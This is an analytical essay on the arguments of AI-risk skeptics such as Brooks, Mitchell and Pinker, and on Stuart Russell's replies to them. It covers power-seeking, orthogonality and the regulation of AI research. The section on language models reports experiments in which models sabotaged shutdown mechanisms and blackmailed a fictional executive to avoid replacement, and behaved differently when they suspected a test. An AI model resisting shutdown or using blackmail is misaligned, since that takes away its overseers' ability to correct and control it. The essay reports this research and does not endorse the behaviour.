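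In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney found some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he thought the claim might not predict much, because it is often impossible to say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, a large bank balance gives much more power to someone who wants to buy things than to someone who wants to be left alone on an island. Tarsney thought the claim was more predictive for an agent with a good chance of getting absolute or near-absolute power.

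Zador's point about retaliation fits this. A robot that people can easily defeat has good reason to behave, whatever it wants, but that reason weakens as defeat becomes less likely. Russell's argument is therefore strongest for machines far more capable than any that existed when he wrote, and "almost any objective" is too broad for weaker ones.

### Would an intelligent machine know better?

Some skeptics deny that a machine could be brilliant at achieving its goals and still have badly wrong ones. Russell calls Brooks (2017), in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, the most explicit critic of the orthogonality thesis. The essay appeared on Brooks's blog in September 2017, and MIT Technology Review ran a version the next month. In the magazine version, as excerpted in Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017),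 Brooks lists AI "that has values different from ours" among the things he says will not happen.

Russell quotes Brooks as saying that no program could be smart enough to "subvert human society" in pursuit of goals people gave it, yet not understand the problems it was causing them. The quotation matches Brooks's blog exactly, but Russell introduces it as a claim that such a program is impossible. Brooks wrote that one would never come to exist in "any version of the real world," which is a prediction about how technology develops.

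Russell answers the stronger claim by arguing that if the best way to achieve a goal causes problems for people, the goal must have left out something they value. The machine may know about the problems, but it has no reason to treat them as problems, because they are "none of its concern." He distinguishes knowing what people want from being motivated by it. A tobacco company, for example, can understand that its customers want to live and still sell them cigarettes.

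This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that understanding guarantees good behavior. But Brooks may have meant that engineers improve machines gradually and would notice a program heading in this direction long before it could subvert anything. Russell's distinction doesn't address that argument, which is closer to LeCun's argument about correction and open to the same doubts.

Russell leaves out the context of the passage, in which Brooks was answering an unnamed proponent of the danger. This person had written that a machine told to maximize paper clips might invent incredible technologies while its decisions remained "just plain dumb." Brooks added that the person had spoken at a conference in Melbourne that summer and wanted mathematical proof that AI systems share human goals. The description would fit Russell, though Brooks withheld the name "as an act of generosity."

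Brooks thought there was no hope of proving AI safe, since large teams can't even prove that a 1,000-line program is safe from hackers. He added that people had lived for thousands of years with horses, which have desires of their own and superhuman strength, without "a single theorem about horses." One of the five remarks Russell quotes without naming the speaker is that nobody tries to prove horses safe. If that remark came from Brooks's essay, Russell listed an aside among the replies that hardly need refuting, and treated the essay's main argument as serious elsewhere in the chapter.

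Brooks did accept a mild version of the problem. After he bought an airline ticket, websites kept showing him advertisements for tickets to the same city, which he blamed on poorly designed evaluation functions. He thought this showed the system was dumb, not superintelligent. Russell would say the same flaw becomes dangerous in a more capable system.

A related argument overstates what a machine needs to be dangerous. According to Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, a malevolent AI would need an intention to act and an understanding of human goals, motivations and behavior. Malevolence may well require both, but Russell's coffee robot could do harm with only an objective and a way to interfere with the person near the switch.

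### Mitchell on common sense

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied to Russell's book in The New York Times soon after it appeared. *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (Mitchell, 2019) discusses Russell's example of a climate-control system that is told to restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides to reduce the human population to zero. Mitchell thinks such a machine makes no sense because it is supposed to surpass people in general wisdom and social skills, yet it lacks common sense.

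Russell's distinction answers that version of the objection, because the machine could know that people would be horrified and carry on regardless. But Mitchell's deeper argument is that goals and intelligence can't be separated in the way Russell needs, because human intelligence is a tightly integrated system that includes emotions, desires and a sense of self. She thinks a generally intelligent machine is many decades and perhaps centuries away, if anyone ever builds one. She expects its objectives to develop along with its other abilities because it would be "embedded in human society and culture." Its common sense, values and social judgment would then restrain it. She also suspects that our supposed weaknesses, such as irrational biases, are part of what makes us generally intelligent.

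She supports this with a question from Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*: "Will a thinking computer be able to add fast?" Hofstadter thought perhaps not. Our neurons constantly carry out complex calculations, but we can't use that ability to add up a grocery bill, and a thinking machine might be similarly cut off from its own fast circuits. But people solved the problem by inventing calculators, and a thinking machine could use one too, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

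Mitchell admits that she can't prove her view. If she is right, nobody will ever build the machine Russell describes, a general intelligence with a fixed objective that someone has inserted. The machines people do build could still be dangerous. Human society also brings up people who understand others very well and exploit them. And if a machine's goals grow out of its experience, designers have less control over them. A skeptic can't rely on both LeCun's reassurance that engineers can change a machine's objective directly and Mitchell's view that objectives will not be easily "inserted" at all. Russell and Mitchell argued the matter again in 2021 on the Munk Debates podcast, where Russell defended the motion that the quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks of our time.

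The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon gave a more precise version of Mitchell's doubt in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022). They argue that the case for the danger uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. To show that a machine could escape human control, people assume it has general intelligence like ours, only more of it. To show that it could have any goal, they assume it has *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. But humans can also reconsider their ends and give some up. If the machine can do this too, orthogonality is in doubt. If it can't, someone needs to show that it would be capable enough to defeat us.

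Russell could answer Müller and Cannon's challenge by choosing instrumental intelligence. He defines superintelligence by the quality of a machine's decisions, and he notes that a self-driving car can be given any address as its destination and won't start rejecting addresses divisible by 17 as its driving improves. The car is a weak example, because nobody thinks it can reflect on anything. But a machine might be very good at thinking about goals and use that skill only to predict and persuade people. If it did revise its own goals, it might not end up with ours. Müller and Cannon do show that the danger doesn't follow from the definitions alone. Someone still has to argue that skill at finding ways to achieve a goal would be enough to take control from people, which depends on what such machines could do.

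### Machines that learn from human writing

Russell's argument was about machines that pursue a fixed objective. Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, then train it further to follow instructions, behave acceptably and complete tasks. Nobody can point to one objective that the finished model maximizes, so the coffee-robot calculation doesn't automatically apply to it.

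LeCun's premise also fits these models badly. Human writing is full of people who fight for their lives, and of fictional computers that do the same. To predict such writing well, a model has to learn what someone under threat would do. It could therefore pick up something like a survival drive without evolving one or any engineer deciding to build it in.

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish tested something close to the coffee robot. They gave models a series of simple problems on a computer and warned them that it would shut down before they finished. Several leading models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to keep working, even when explicitly instructed not to interfere with it. In the most extreme case, a model did so 97 percent of the time.

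The cause is less clear. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found in 2025 that in their version of the experiment the resistance vanished when the instructions clearly gave shutdown priority. That suggests some models resisted because it was unclear whether finishing their task or allowing shutdown mattered more. Schlatter and his colleagues also found that the wording had a large effect, but some models interfered despite explicit instructions. Resistance also depended on how strongly the prompt suggested that the model's own survival was at stake. That would make no difference to a robot whose only goal was to fetch coffee, so the models may partly have been imitating human behavior.

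*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), an Anthropic experiment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, tests the distinction between knowing what is right and being moved to do it. The experiment put sixteen models in charge of email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose him, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 percent of runs. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then went ahead, so the understanding that Brooks and Mitchell expected of an intelligent machine did not prevent the blackmail.

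The researchers had designed the situation to leave the model almost no way out except blackmail, and they reported no such behavior in real use. Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which it said it thought the situation was real, and in under 7 percent of those in which it said it thought it was being tested. This could mean that the danger is greater outside the laboratory, though what a model writes about its beliefs may not determine its behavior.

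## How well do Steven Pinker's arguments fit the types?

Steven Pinker is a Harvard psychologist who has long studied language and the mind. Many readers know him better for arguing that people almost everywhere are living longer, safer lives and that pessimists refuse to notice. Both interests shape his doubts about AI. He thinks people who fear it misunderstand intelligence and underrate the habits that made earlier technologies safe. Russell answers him in the chapter under "silence" on page 158 and under "avoid putting in human goals" on pages 165 to 169. Those pages cover less than half of what Pinker had argued by 2019.

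### Pinker's case before the book

*Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* is Pinker's (2015) answer to Edge's question about machines that think. He accepted that a machine could in principle exceed the human mind, but he doubted that anyone would have the economic motive to build one, since a device that drives a car, for example, has no need to attract a mate or avoid putrid carrion. He wrote that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away, "just as it always has been," and compared the fear of it to the panic over the Y2K bug. Many people had expected that bug, a fault in how old programs stored dates, to crash the world's computers on January 1, 2000.

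Pinker also found it bizarre to think that roboticists would leave out safeguards, since common sense had led the designers of table saws and space heaters to include them. He argued that AI was progressing so slowly that people would have plenty of time to learn from each version, "wielding the screwdriver at every stage."

Pinker made the case more systematically in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018) adapts the relevant pages. One of the two mistakes he describes is confusing intelligence with motivation, which people do because natural selection gave humans both cleverness and a wish to dominate. Zador and LeCun made the same argument a year later. Pinker compares the fear of AI to a worry that jets, having surpassed eagles at flying, will swoop down and seize our cattle.

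Pinker thinks of intelligence as a collection of gadgets, each able to pursue certain goals in a certain domain. Other people imagine it as a "wish-granting potion" of which animals have a little, humans more, and a future computer an unlimited amount. If Pinker is right, it makes no sense to ask when AI will exceed human-level intelligence. He added that he knew of no project to build artificial general intelligence, but DeepMind and OpenAI had both said that this was their aim.

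Pinker then turned to the King Midas problem, whose best-known examples include a machine that floods a town to keep the water behind a dam at the right level and one that turns everything into paper clips. He called such stories "self-refuting" because they require people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine, yet foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require a machine that can rewire brains but makes elementary mistakes about what people meant. He argued that balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker intends are part of intelligence, so a machine that can't do them isn't intelligent.

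Pinker repeated much of this in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, his essay for the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*, as part of a larger argument that norms and institutions determine what a technology does to people far more than the machines themselves do. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum told a class that included Pinker not to work on speech recognition, because its only use would be government surveillance. Pinker answers that repression hasn't grown with technology. Governments jailed and guillotined thinkers when people still wrote with quills, and the most technologically advanced countries now score highest for democracy and human rights. He expects the same norms to domesticate AI.

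### The culture of safety

On page 158, Russell says Pinker argues that the "culture of safety in advanced societies" will ensure that people eliminate all serious risks from AI, and that it is therefore inappropriate and counterproductive to call attention to them. The quoted phrase comes from Pinker's *Possible Minds* essay, which Russell cites, but neither claim appears there.

In the essay, Pinker appeals to the historical record. Western societies once tolerated shocking rates of death in factories, homes and vehicles. Engineers and governments then studied accident statistics and changed designs and rules, and death rates fell by more than 95 percent from their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. Pinker complains that prophets of AI disaster write as if none of this had happened. He doesn't tell them to be quiet or promise that the risks will disappear. In the Popular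 Science adaptation, he writes that nobody can rule out a cataclysm and that he isn't doing so. Russell goes further in his endnote than in his main text, describing the essay as an argument that safety problems will "necessarily" turn out in our favor.

Russell could have found better support in an article that Pinker adapted from *Enlightenment Now* for the Globe and Mail, a Canadian newspaper, where he does argue that warnings can do harm. Pinker says that fear of a "missile gap" that didn't exist set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and that fear of weapons Saddam Hussein might have been developing was used to justify the invasion of Iraq. He also argues that expecting doom can make people selfish. In a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, most of those who thought their way of life would probably end within a century agreed that people should concentrate on looking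 after themselves and those they love.

That is close to "counterproductive," and Pinker lists AI among the false alarms. But he ends by asking people to rank threats and work on the real ones, and insists that this is the opposite of complacency. So "silence" is a fair inference about his view of AI warnings, but Russell was wrong to present it as the argument of an essay about something else.

The book had already drawn criticism from people who study existential risk, or threats to humanity's survival. One of them, Phil Torres, warned Salon readers not to assume Pinker's scholarship was reliable, according to Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*, on the forum LessWrong, disputes his claim that few writers on technological risk think about the psychological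 effects of constant talk of doom. According to the critique, many have thought about these effects at length, and some deliberately describe how well the future could go.

Russell's reply to Pinker is better than his paraphrase of him. He writes that a culture of safety consists of people who point out what could fail and find ways to prevent it. He compares telling them not to bother, because the culture will take care of it, to saying that nobody should call an ambulance after a hit-and-run because somebody will. Pinker supports this point in his own essay when he praises Norbert Wiener's idea that a healthy society lets what its members notice, which would include AI risks, influence how it is governed.

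Pinker's evidence is also of little use for predicting a first accident too large for anyone to recover from, because engineers made cars and factories safer by studying thousands of accidents that other people survived. He has to assume that AI will fail in small ways that engineers can learn from before it can fail in a large one. It may well do so, but the fall in traffic deaths is not evidence that it will.

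### What the ellipsis left out

The passage about "alpha-male psychology" on page 166 comes from the Edge answer. Russell quotes Pinker's complaint that people imagine robots that want to depose their masters and, after an ellipsis, his remark that few prophets consider that AI might develop "along female lines," able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate. Russell calls this a "gender-based analysis."

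The ellipsis replaces the three sentences that contain Pinker's argument. He says that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, that being smart is different from wanting something, and that despots and serial killers are products of natural selection in one species of primate. Without those sentences, he seems to be making a joke about men. Russell does quote part of the missing text two pages later, as evidence that Pinker seems to agree with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. But a reader of the chapter doesn't learn that Pinker explained where the urge to dominate comes from.

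Still, the cut didn't help Russell much, because his answer works against the full passage too. Just before it, Pinker asks whether an intelligent system would deliberately disable its safeguards, and replies, "Why would it want to?" Russell's account of instrumental goals answers that question directly by explaining that power could be useful to a machine even if, as Pinker had shown, the machine needn't *enjoy* it.

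The Spectrum extract is less accurate about Pinker than the book is. In the extract, Russell attributes to Pinker the view that bad behavior comes from certain kinds of objectives and that everything will be fine if people leave them out. In the book, Russell calls this a common line of reasoning and quotes Pinker as saying something similar. Pinker never thought leaving out the urge to dominate would be enough, which is why he went on to discuss accidents, tests and safeguards.

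### Conflicting goals, and a useful clue

On page 168, Russell addresses Pinker's charge that the disaster stories are self-refuting. He quotes the half about a machine too brilliant to make such stupid mistakes but omits the half about people too foolish to test it. He also quotes the claim that choosing an action that best satisfies conflicting goals "is intelligence."

Russell answers that the difficulty is that a machine's goals don't include everything people care about, and under the standard model it has no reason to take the rest into account. Decision theorists worked out long ago how to balance goals, but a machine that did this perfectly could still neglect whatever its goals omit.

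But Russell then concedes, on page 169, that it would seem stupid for a machine to change the color of the sky in pursuit of some other goal and ignore people's obvious displeasure. It seems stupid because people notice when others are upset and usually want to avoid upsetting them, even over a preference they had never heard of. People care about what others want and are aware that they don't fully know what that is. Russell builds both characteristics into his own proposal.

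Pinker counts acting on what people mean as part of intelligence, while Russell thinks somebody has to invent a design that does it. Pinker is right that nobody would call a machine wise if it misread every instruction. But Russell's reply to Brooks also applies here, because a machine can understand a request and still lack the motive to carry it out. Pinker can't easily deny this, since he insists that being smart is different from wanting something.

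### Pinker's arguments against the types

Pinker added several arguments in a podcast he recorded with Russell in June 2020, the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI*. The table includes them, though Russell could not have sorted them in his book, which came out eight months earlier.

| Pinker's argument | Nearest type | How well it fits |
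|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" could be replaced with "magic," because intelligence is not one quantity | It's complicated | Well |
| Intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate | Avoid putting in human goals | Well |
| An iPhone doesn't fight for its life, and a bee gives its life for the colony | Avoid putting in human goals | Well; he is answering the claim that any goal makes survival useful |
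| A machine that pursues one goal regardless of everything else is unintelligent, so the stories are self-refuting | Avoid putting in human goals | Partly; this is about competence, not drives |
| Engineers will test a system before they give it control | None | Nothing under "can't we just" covers it |
| A culture of safety will keep AI in hand | Silence | Poorly; it is closer to denial |
| Human-level AI is always 15 to 25 years away | It's too soon to worry | Well |
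| Most experts on AI aren't losing sleep | We're the experts | Well |
| Dave disabled HAL, the computer in *2001*, with a screwdriver | Switch it off | Well |
| Fear deprived people of nuclear power and modified crops | Whataboutery | Partly; he is describing a harm that fear has done |
| People have a limited "worry budget" | Whataboutery or silence | Partly; it is a claim about priorities |
| Tiny chances of infinite harm would justify precautions against killer gerbils | None | Russell's case doesn't use this reasoning |
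| Nobody can forecast technology far ahead | It's too soon to worry | Poorly; it also undermines confidence that AI is far off |
| Knowledge requires slow experiments in the physical world | None | Kelly made the same point, and the chapter leaves it out |

Pinker's arguments fall under at least seven of Russell's types, most of which the chapter illustrates with other people's arguments. Pinker's remark about experts who aren't losing sleep illustrates "we're the experts" better than the passage about weavers that Russell quotes from Etzioni. His arguments about how much attention a danger deserves fit worst, because Russell built his catalogue to sort reasons for thinking that the danger is unreal or easy to avoid.

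### The worry budget and the killer gerbils

In the Globe and Mail article, Pinker writes that humanity has "a finite budget of resources, brainpower and anxiety." He argues that climate change and nuclear war are definite dangers that will take immense effort to reduce, and that people will feel less urgency about them if they are listed alongside exotic ones. Psychologists have found that people judge how likely something is by how easily they can picture it, so a science-fiction plot can seem as likely as a real hazard.

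Pinker's concern that work on AI risk takes effort away from problems such as climate change resembles whataboutery because it directs attention elsewhere, but asking how to divide scarce effort isn't evasive. However, Pinker doesn't say how many people work on AI risk, or whether they would otherwise have worked on the climate. A computer scientist who studies how machines learn preferences may have little to offer a team designing carbon taxes. At the end of the chapter, Russell quotes Scott Alexander's joke that skeptics and believers both want a couple of bright people to start on the problem and nobody to panic. If believers ask for no more than that, they divert very little effort from other problems. Pinker had counted several institutes devoted to such risks and thought believers were already asking for more.

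In the podcast, Pinker describes a line of reasoning he attributes to people who study existential risk. By this reasoning, extinction is an almost infinite loss because it would also prevent the birth of everyone who might have lived afterward. Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so even a minute probability of extinction produces an enormous number. Pinker objects that the same calculation works for anything that isn't logically impossible, and he asks whether people should take steps against the evolution of toxic gerbils that nibble everyone to death.

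Pinker is right that expected-harm calculations fail when the loss is infinite. Any probability above zero then gives an infinite expected harm, so people can't use the calculation to decide whether to spend their money on AI or on gerbils. But this defect matters only when the probability is tiny. A one percent chance of killing eight billion people gives an expected 80 million deaths, without counting future generations. At one in a trillion, the figure is less than a hundredth of one death. Russell's argument needs a probability that isn't tiny, and he never relies on infinite harm.

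The question is then whether the chance of disaster is closer to one in a hundred or one in a trillion, and here Pinker's arguments conflict. He writes in the Globe and Mail that a stated probability for a rare event in a complex system is "essentially a readout of the assessor's subjective confidence." In the podcast, he says that the best forecasters do no better than chance after about five years. He also cites *2001: A Space Odyssey*, whose makers imagined suspended animation and trips to Jupiter but still pictured people using typewriters. If people know so little about the future, nobody can know that the risk is infinitesimal either.

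Pinker's point about experiments is harder to answer. He compares the superintelligence in disaster stories to Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and momentum of every particle and can calculate everything that will happen. A real system, he argues, has to learn about the world one domain at a time, no faster than events unfold. He also quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who points out that an AI with a brilliant design for a faster chip would still need a factory, with a power supply, airlocks and imported materials.

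These limits would slow a machine's progress, as Kelly had argued, but they don't guarantee that people stay in control, because people learn about the world in the same slow way. Russell's machine needs to make better decisions than its opponents, which it can do without knowing everything.

### The exchange of June 2020

For the first hour of the podcast, Pinker and Russell mostly agreed. Both thought that deep learning, which trains large networks on huge numbers of examples, would not lead to general intelligence without other ideas. Russell said that when people told him they would surpass humans by making such systems a thousand times larger, "I just smile." Pinker thought the field had already stalled, because a search for music players without a camera listed players and described their cameras.

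When the host, Lucas Perry, turned to existential risk, Pinker spoke first. He called superintelligence a "dubious extrapolation" and said that in many discussions the word could be replaced with "magic" or "miracle" and the sentence would read the same. He said people imagine a system that cures cancer or ends war in the Middle East, but don't explain what its intelligence would consist of.

Pinker then divided the disaster stories into two varieties. He dismissed the one in which an intelligent machine wants to dominate, as he had in 2015. This time he also answered the argument that any goal makes survival useful, saying that his iPhone takes no steps to stop him from dropping it into a toilet, and that a bee that stings an intruder dies because evolution programmed it to serve the colony.

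Pinker's iPhone is a poor example because it doesn't plan. His bee is a better one, because it shows that a system can pursue a goal that requires its own death. Russell could accept that, since he thinks a machine would value survival only as a means to its goal. A bee protects itself on most days because it has to be alive to gather nectar. Pinker refuted the claim that every intelligent system must preserve itself "at all costs," but Russell's claim is weaker than that.

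In the other variety Pinker discusses, the machine causes collateral damage by pursuing a single goal. He said that even stupid artifacts have several goals, since a car has brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter as well as an engine. He thought it so obviously moronic to give one vague goal to an untested machine that controls the planet's infrastructure that nobody needed to warn engineers against it. In support, he cited Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about building bridges that don't fall down, because they just call it building bridges. Pinker took this to mean that safety is already part of the job. But Russell wants to replace the standard model because it isn't safe, so he more plausibly meant that safety should be part of the job.

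Russell began his reply with the gerbils. If people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to breed them, he said, wouldn't Pinker want to ask whether that was a good idea? In the book, Russell had given much the same answer to the unnamed researcher who compared superintelligence to a black hole.

Russell answered the charge of magic with more than the chapter's comparison with chimpanzees. He pointed out that machines already make superhuman decisions at Go, and he listed what makes Go easy. The player sees the whole board, knows all the rules, has a couple of hundred legal moves at a time, and finishes after a couple of hundred turns. In the real world, a person sees only part of what matters, has to learn the rules along the way, and controls about 600 muscles several times a second for years. AI researchers try to remove these restrictions one by one. If they removed them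 all and kept the quality of the decisions, they would have a machine that outperforms people in general. Russell called this conceivable and said he was "not necessarily saying plausible." He was reasonably confident that it would happen by the end of the century, a more cautious forecast than most experts gave.

This gives "superintelligence" a meaning that doesn't depend on a single scale, which answers the complaint that the word is empty. But it doesn't show that the restrictions can be removed, and Pinker never really replied to it.

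### Who was attacking a straw man?

Russell then accused Pinker of "putting up one straw man after another," citing the machine that makes paper clips as an example. He said Bostrom doesn't consider it a likely way for humanity to end and meant it as a thought experiment about how badly people judge the consequences of an innocent-looking goal.

Pinker replied that he had taken care to avoid straw men, and that the example of a machine giving people tumors to find a cure for cancer came from Russell's own book. It did, as Russell had just said. Pinker read such examples as predictions and found them absurd, but Russell intended them as counterexamples, like the ones philosophers use. Russell said that G. E. Moore wasn't naive when he objected in this way to defining good action as whatever produces the most pleasure.

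Pinker accepted that an extremely powerful machine with a single goal would be a menace, but he said it would be "self-evidently unintelligent." Russell answered that the number of goals doesn't matter. A machine that can weigh many goals against one another can rank all possible futures from best to worst, and that ranking is in effect a single goal. A list of a thousand goals could still leave out a million other things, such as the color of the sky, which nobody lists because nobody has thought of changing it. The machine would then tend to push the omitted things to extremes, because doing so helps it achieve the goals on its list.

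Suppose a machine divides 100 hours of work among ten things people care about, and the benefit from each is the square root of the hours spent on it, so each extra hour adds less benefit than the one before.

| Goals on the machine's list | Hours for each listed goal | Hours for each missing goal | Total benefit to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| 9 | 11.1 | 0 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | None missing | 31.6 |

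Pinker is right that more goals help, since nine of the ten yield 95 percent of the possible benefit, but Russell is right that the missing goal still gets nothing. People can live with that if the missing goal is the color of the sky. If it is breathable air, the other nine are worthless, and adding up the benefits gives the wrong answer. The number of goals matters, but less than whether people can be sure of listing everything they can't live without.

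Russell called the will to dominate "another straw man" and said he knew of no serious thinker on existential risk who considered it the problem. Pinker had already said in *Enlightenment Now* that evil robots were starting to look too kitschy to take seriously and that people now worried about King Midas, so he had less reason to lead with evil robots in 2020. Later in the exchange, he made the same accusation against Russell, saying that AI researchers don't need a warning against giving a machine total power and the sole aim of making people happy, so "that's the straw man." Russell challenged him to write down the correct objective in his next paper, so that Bostrom and others could look for ways it would fail. Pinker didn't, and on his view he didn't need to, because he didn't want anyone to build a machine that would require such an objective.

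### Testing, and the Pentium

Pinker repeatedly appealed to testing. He said engineers should test "the living daylights" out of any system before giving it control over anything. Russell called that optimistic for something more powerful than the human race. He said Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of multiplications and still missed an error in the circuit, though the famous fault was in division. A mathematical proof that the circuit worked as intended would have found the error. The task is much harder for AI, because the designer has to predict how the machine and the rest of the world will behave together.

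The Pentium shows that a system can pass an enormous number of tests and still be faulty. But a user found the fault after the chip went on sale, and Intel replaced the chips, which is the kind of gradual correction Pinker has in mind. That correction worked because a faulty chip can't stop users from returning it. Neither man mentioned that a capable machine might recognize a test and behave differently, as later experiments suggest some models do.

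Pinker then made his best argument, which was that if the world is too complicated for engineers to foresee everything a machine might do, it is also too complicated for the machine to foresee everything people might do. Yet in the disaster stories, the machine's plans always work. Russell agreed that some of the fears were "nonphysical," such as a machine that predicts what someone will say at a particular millisecond a century from now. But he thought a system could do global harm without such powers. He returned to the fossil-fuel industry, the example he had used against LeCun, and credited the inventor Danny Hillis with the idea of treating it as a machine. Pinker's simpler explanation was that people like energy, fossil fuels are the most convenient source, and nobody has had to pay for the damage.

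### Where each of them moved

Russell conceded that, if he had to bet, he didn't find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, after which people would either work out how to make AI safe or severely restrict further development.

This is milder in tone than Russell's magazine extract, but it doesn't contradict the extract's argument. He had written in Spectrum that success in AI "in its current form" could well be catastrophic, and in the podcast he predicted that people would change that form. His prediction is close to Pinker's account of how societies tame technology, and Russell said that they mainly disagreed about how to bring about the good outcome they both expected. He thought that people had to talk about how AI could fail. He said that claiming nothing could go wrong was more like the party committee at Chernobyl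 than a culture of safety.

Russell also admitted that his own proposal could fail. People's preferences change, and a machine built to satisfy them might do so more easily by altering them. He didn't know how to separate reasonable from unreasonable influence.

Pinker also shifted his position, saying that "perhaps I have overestimated the common sense of the AI community" and that its members might need a warning about the absurdity of building such an optimizer. At the end he said that he and Russell agreed about most of AI, but that the word "existential" didn't help with ordinary concerns about safety.

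Pinker and Russell never settled whether stories about badly designed imaginary machines are relevant to the machines companies will build. Pinker expected tools for specific problems, while Russell expected systems that act on the whole world and cited social media as an early example.

Russell and Pinker also drew opposite lessons from nuclear power. Russell thought the industry had ruined its prospects by paying too little attention to the risks. Pinker thought an irrational fear of small risks had deprived the world of clean energy, and that nuclear accidents had killed far fewer people than fossil fuels do. Both can be right, since the accidents caused the fear. To avoid the nuclear industry's fate, an AI company would have to follow Russell's advice and prevent accidents, but it would also need the public to follow Pinker's and judge any accident in proportion to the harm it did.

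### Pinker in 2026

In September 2026, Pinker published an open letter in Quillette to Scott Alexander, who had challenged him to a public debate on AI. According to the Chinese technology site IT Home (2026), which drew on a report in The Decoder, Pinker declined, calling debates a spectator sport. He still thought that people exaggerated the danger of extinction and that the paper-clip story was based on confusing intelligence with a wish to dominate. But he admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. He now takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously. Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that such models will at some point exceed human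 intelligence. He complained that Pinker had found further progress implausible at every stage since GPT-2 in 2019. Alexander's extrapolation doesn't address Pinker's point, repeated in his letter, that knowledge depends on slow experiments. But Pinker no longer relies on the common sense that went into table saws, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control.

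## Does loyalty to the field explain the skeptics' replies?

Russell thinks many skeptics argue badly because they are defending AI against people they see as its enemies, which he calls tribalism. The three deflections should show this most clearly, because someone who accepts that a danger is real and still argues for doing nothing about it must have some reason other than doubt about the danger. But the people Russell quotes were less opposed to action than he suggests, and some had publicly supported the safety work he accuses them of avoiding.

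### The leap from a risk to a ban

To explain the reply "you can't control research," Russell imagines a researcher who hears someone discussing risks and concludes, "They must be proposing a ban on my research!!" (page 154). He doesn't name or quote anyone who reasoned this way. The closest thing to a test is a debate he joined on June 30, 2015, at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the think tank behind the Luddite Award. He appeared with Nate Soares of MIRI, the computer scientist Manuela Veloso, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson.

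None of them proposed a ban. According to FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?*, Soares said the call to action was not "Stop doing AI." He objected that people were spending billions of dollars a year making machines more capable and very little time making them conform to humanity's goals. Atkinson still accused some panelists of advocating Luddism, which is roughly the leap Russell describes. But a nervous listener could have heard a hint of a ban in Russell's own remarks. According to CIO's *The Terminator Question*, he wanted research to continue, but with the possibility of halting it before things got out of hand.

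In the book, Russell allows that the leap makes sense for someone worried only about the gorilla problem. People could solve that problem by never building superintelligent machines, which would require some limits on research. He thinks the leap makes no sense for the King Midas problem, which calls for better objectives, not less research. Similarly, an engineer who discusses containment failures at nuclear plants wants better containment and has nothing against nuclear physics.

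Russell's distinction holds only while there is still time to find the better design. If machines become dangerously capable before anyone knows how to give them the right objective, people worried about the King Midas problem have the same reason to want a halt as people worried about the gorilla problem.

Russell also denies that research is impossible to control, citing the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 and the later bans on germline editing. The biologists had paused their research before the meeting. At Asilomar, they matched precautions to the risks of each kind of experiment and ruled out a few kinds, including some with toxin genes. They then resumed most of their research under rules, which is closer to what Russell wanted in 2015 than to a ban.

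The rules had force because the National Institutes of Health adopted them and paid for nearly all basic medical research in the United States. No single funder has that power over AI. Russell puts investment in AI from venture funds, governments and corporations at tens of billions of dollars a year (page 6).

The consensus on germline editing was also less firm than it looks. An international summit in 2015 did not rule out future uses, asking only for restraint until there was "broad societal consensus." In March 2019, after He Jiankui's announcement, leading scientists called for a formal moratorium, which suggests they no longer trusted informal restraint.

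Russell's admission that nobody had devised a plausible way to restrict AI research is now somewhat out of date. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. Training on that scale needs a huge data center, which inspectors can find about as easily as a fertility clinic. But as methods improve, developers need less computing for the same capability, so any fixed threshold will gradually miss more of the systems it was meant to cover.

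### Safer cars and nuclear reactors

Russell learned the word *whataboutery* from an adviser to a British politician. Whatever the politician spoke about, someone in the audience would ask about the plight of the Palestinians. Russell applies the word to people who respond to any mention of AI's risks by asking about its benefits.

Russell's first example is Etzioni's remark that "doom-and-gloom predictions often fail to consider the potential benefits" of AI, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe had already called this argument dubious in their MIT Technology Review article, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They added that even Etzioni had acknowledged the long-term challenges, a point Russell leaves out of his chapter. Inverse quotes Etzioni as saying that malevolent AI is "a reasonable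 thing to think about" over 50 or 100 years or more. That makes him a better example of "it's too soon" than of someone changing the subject.
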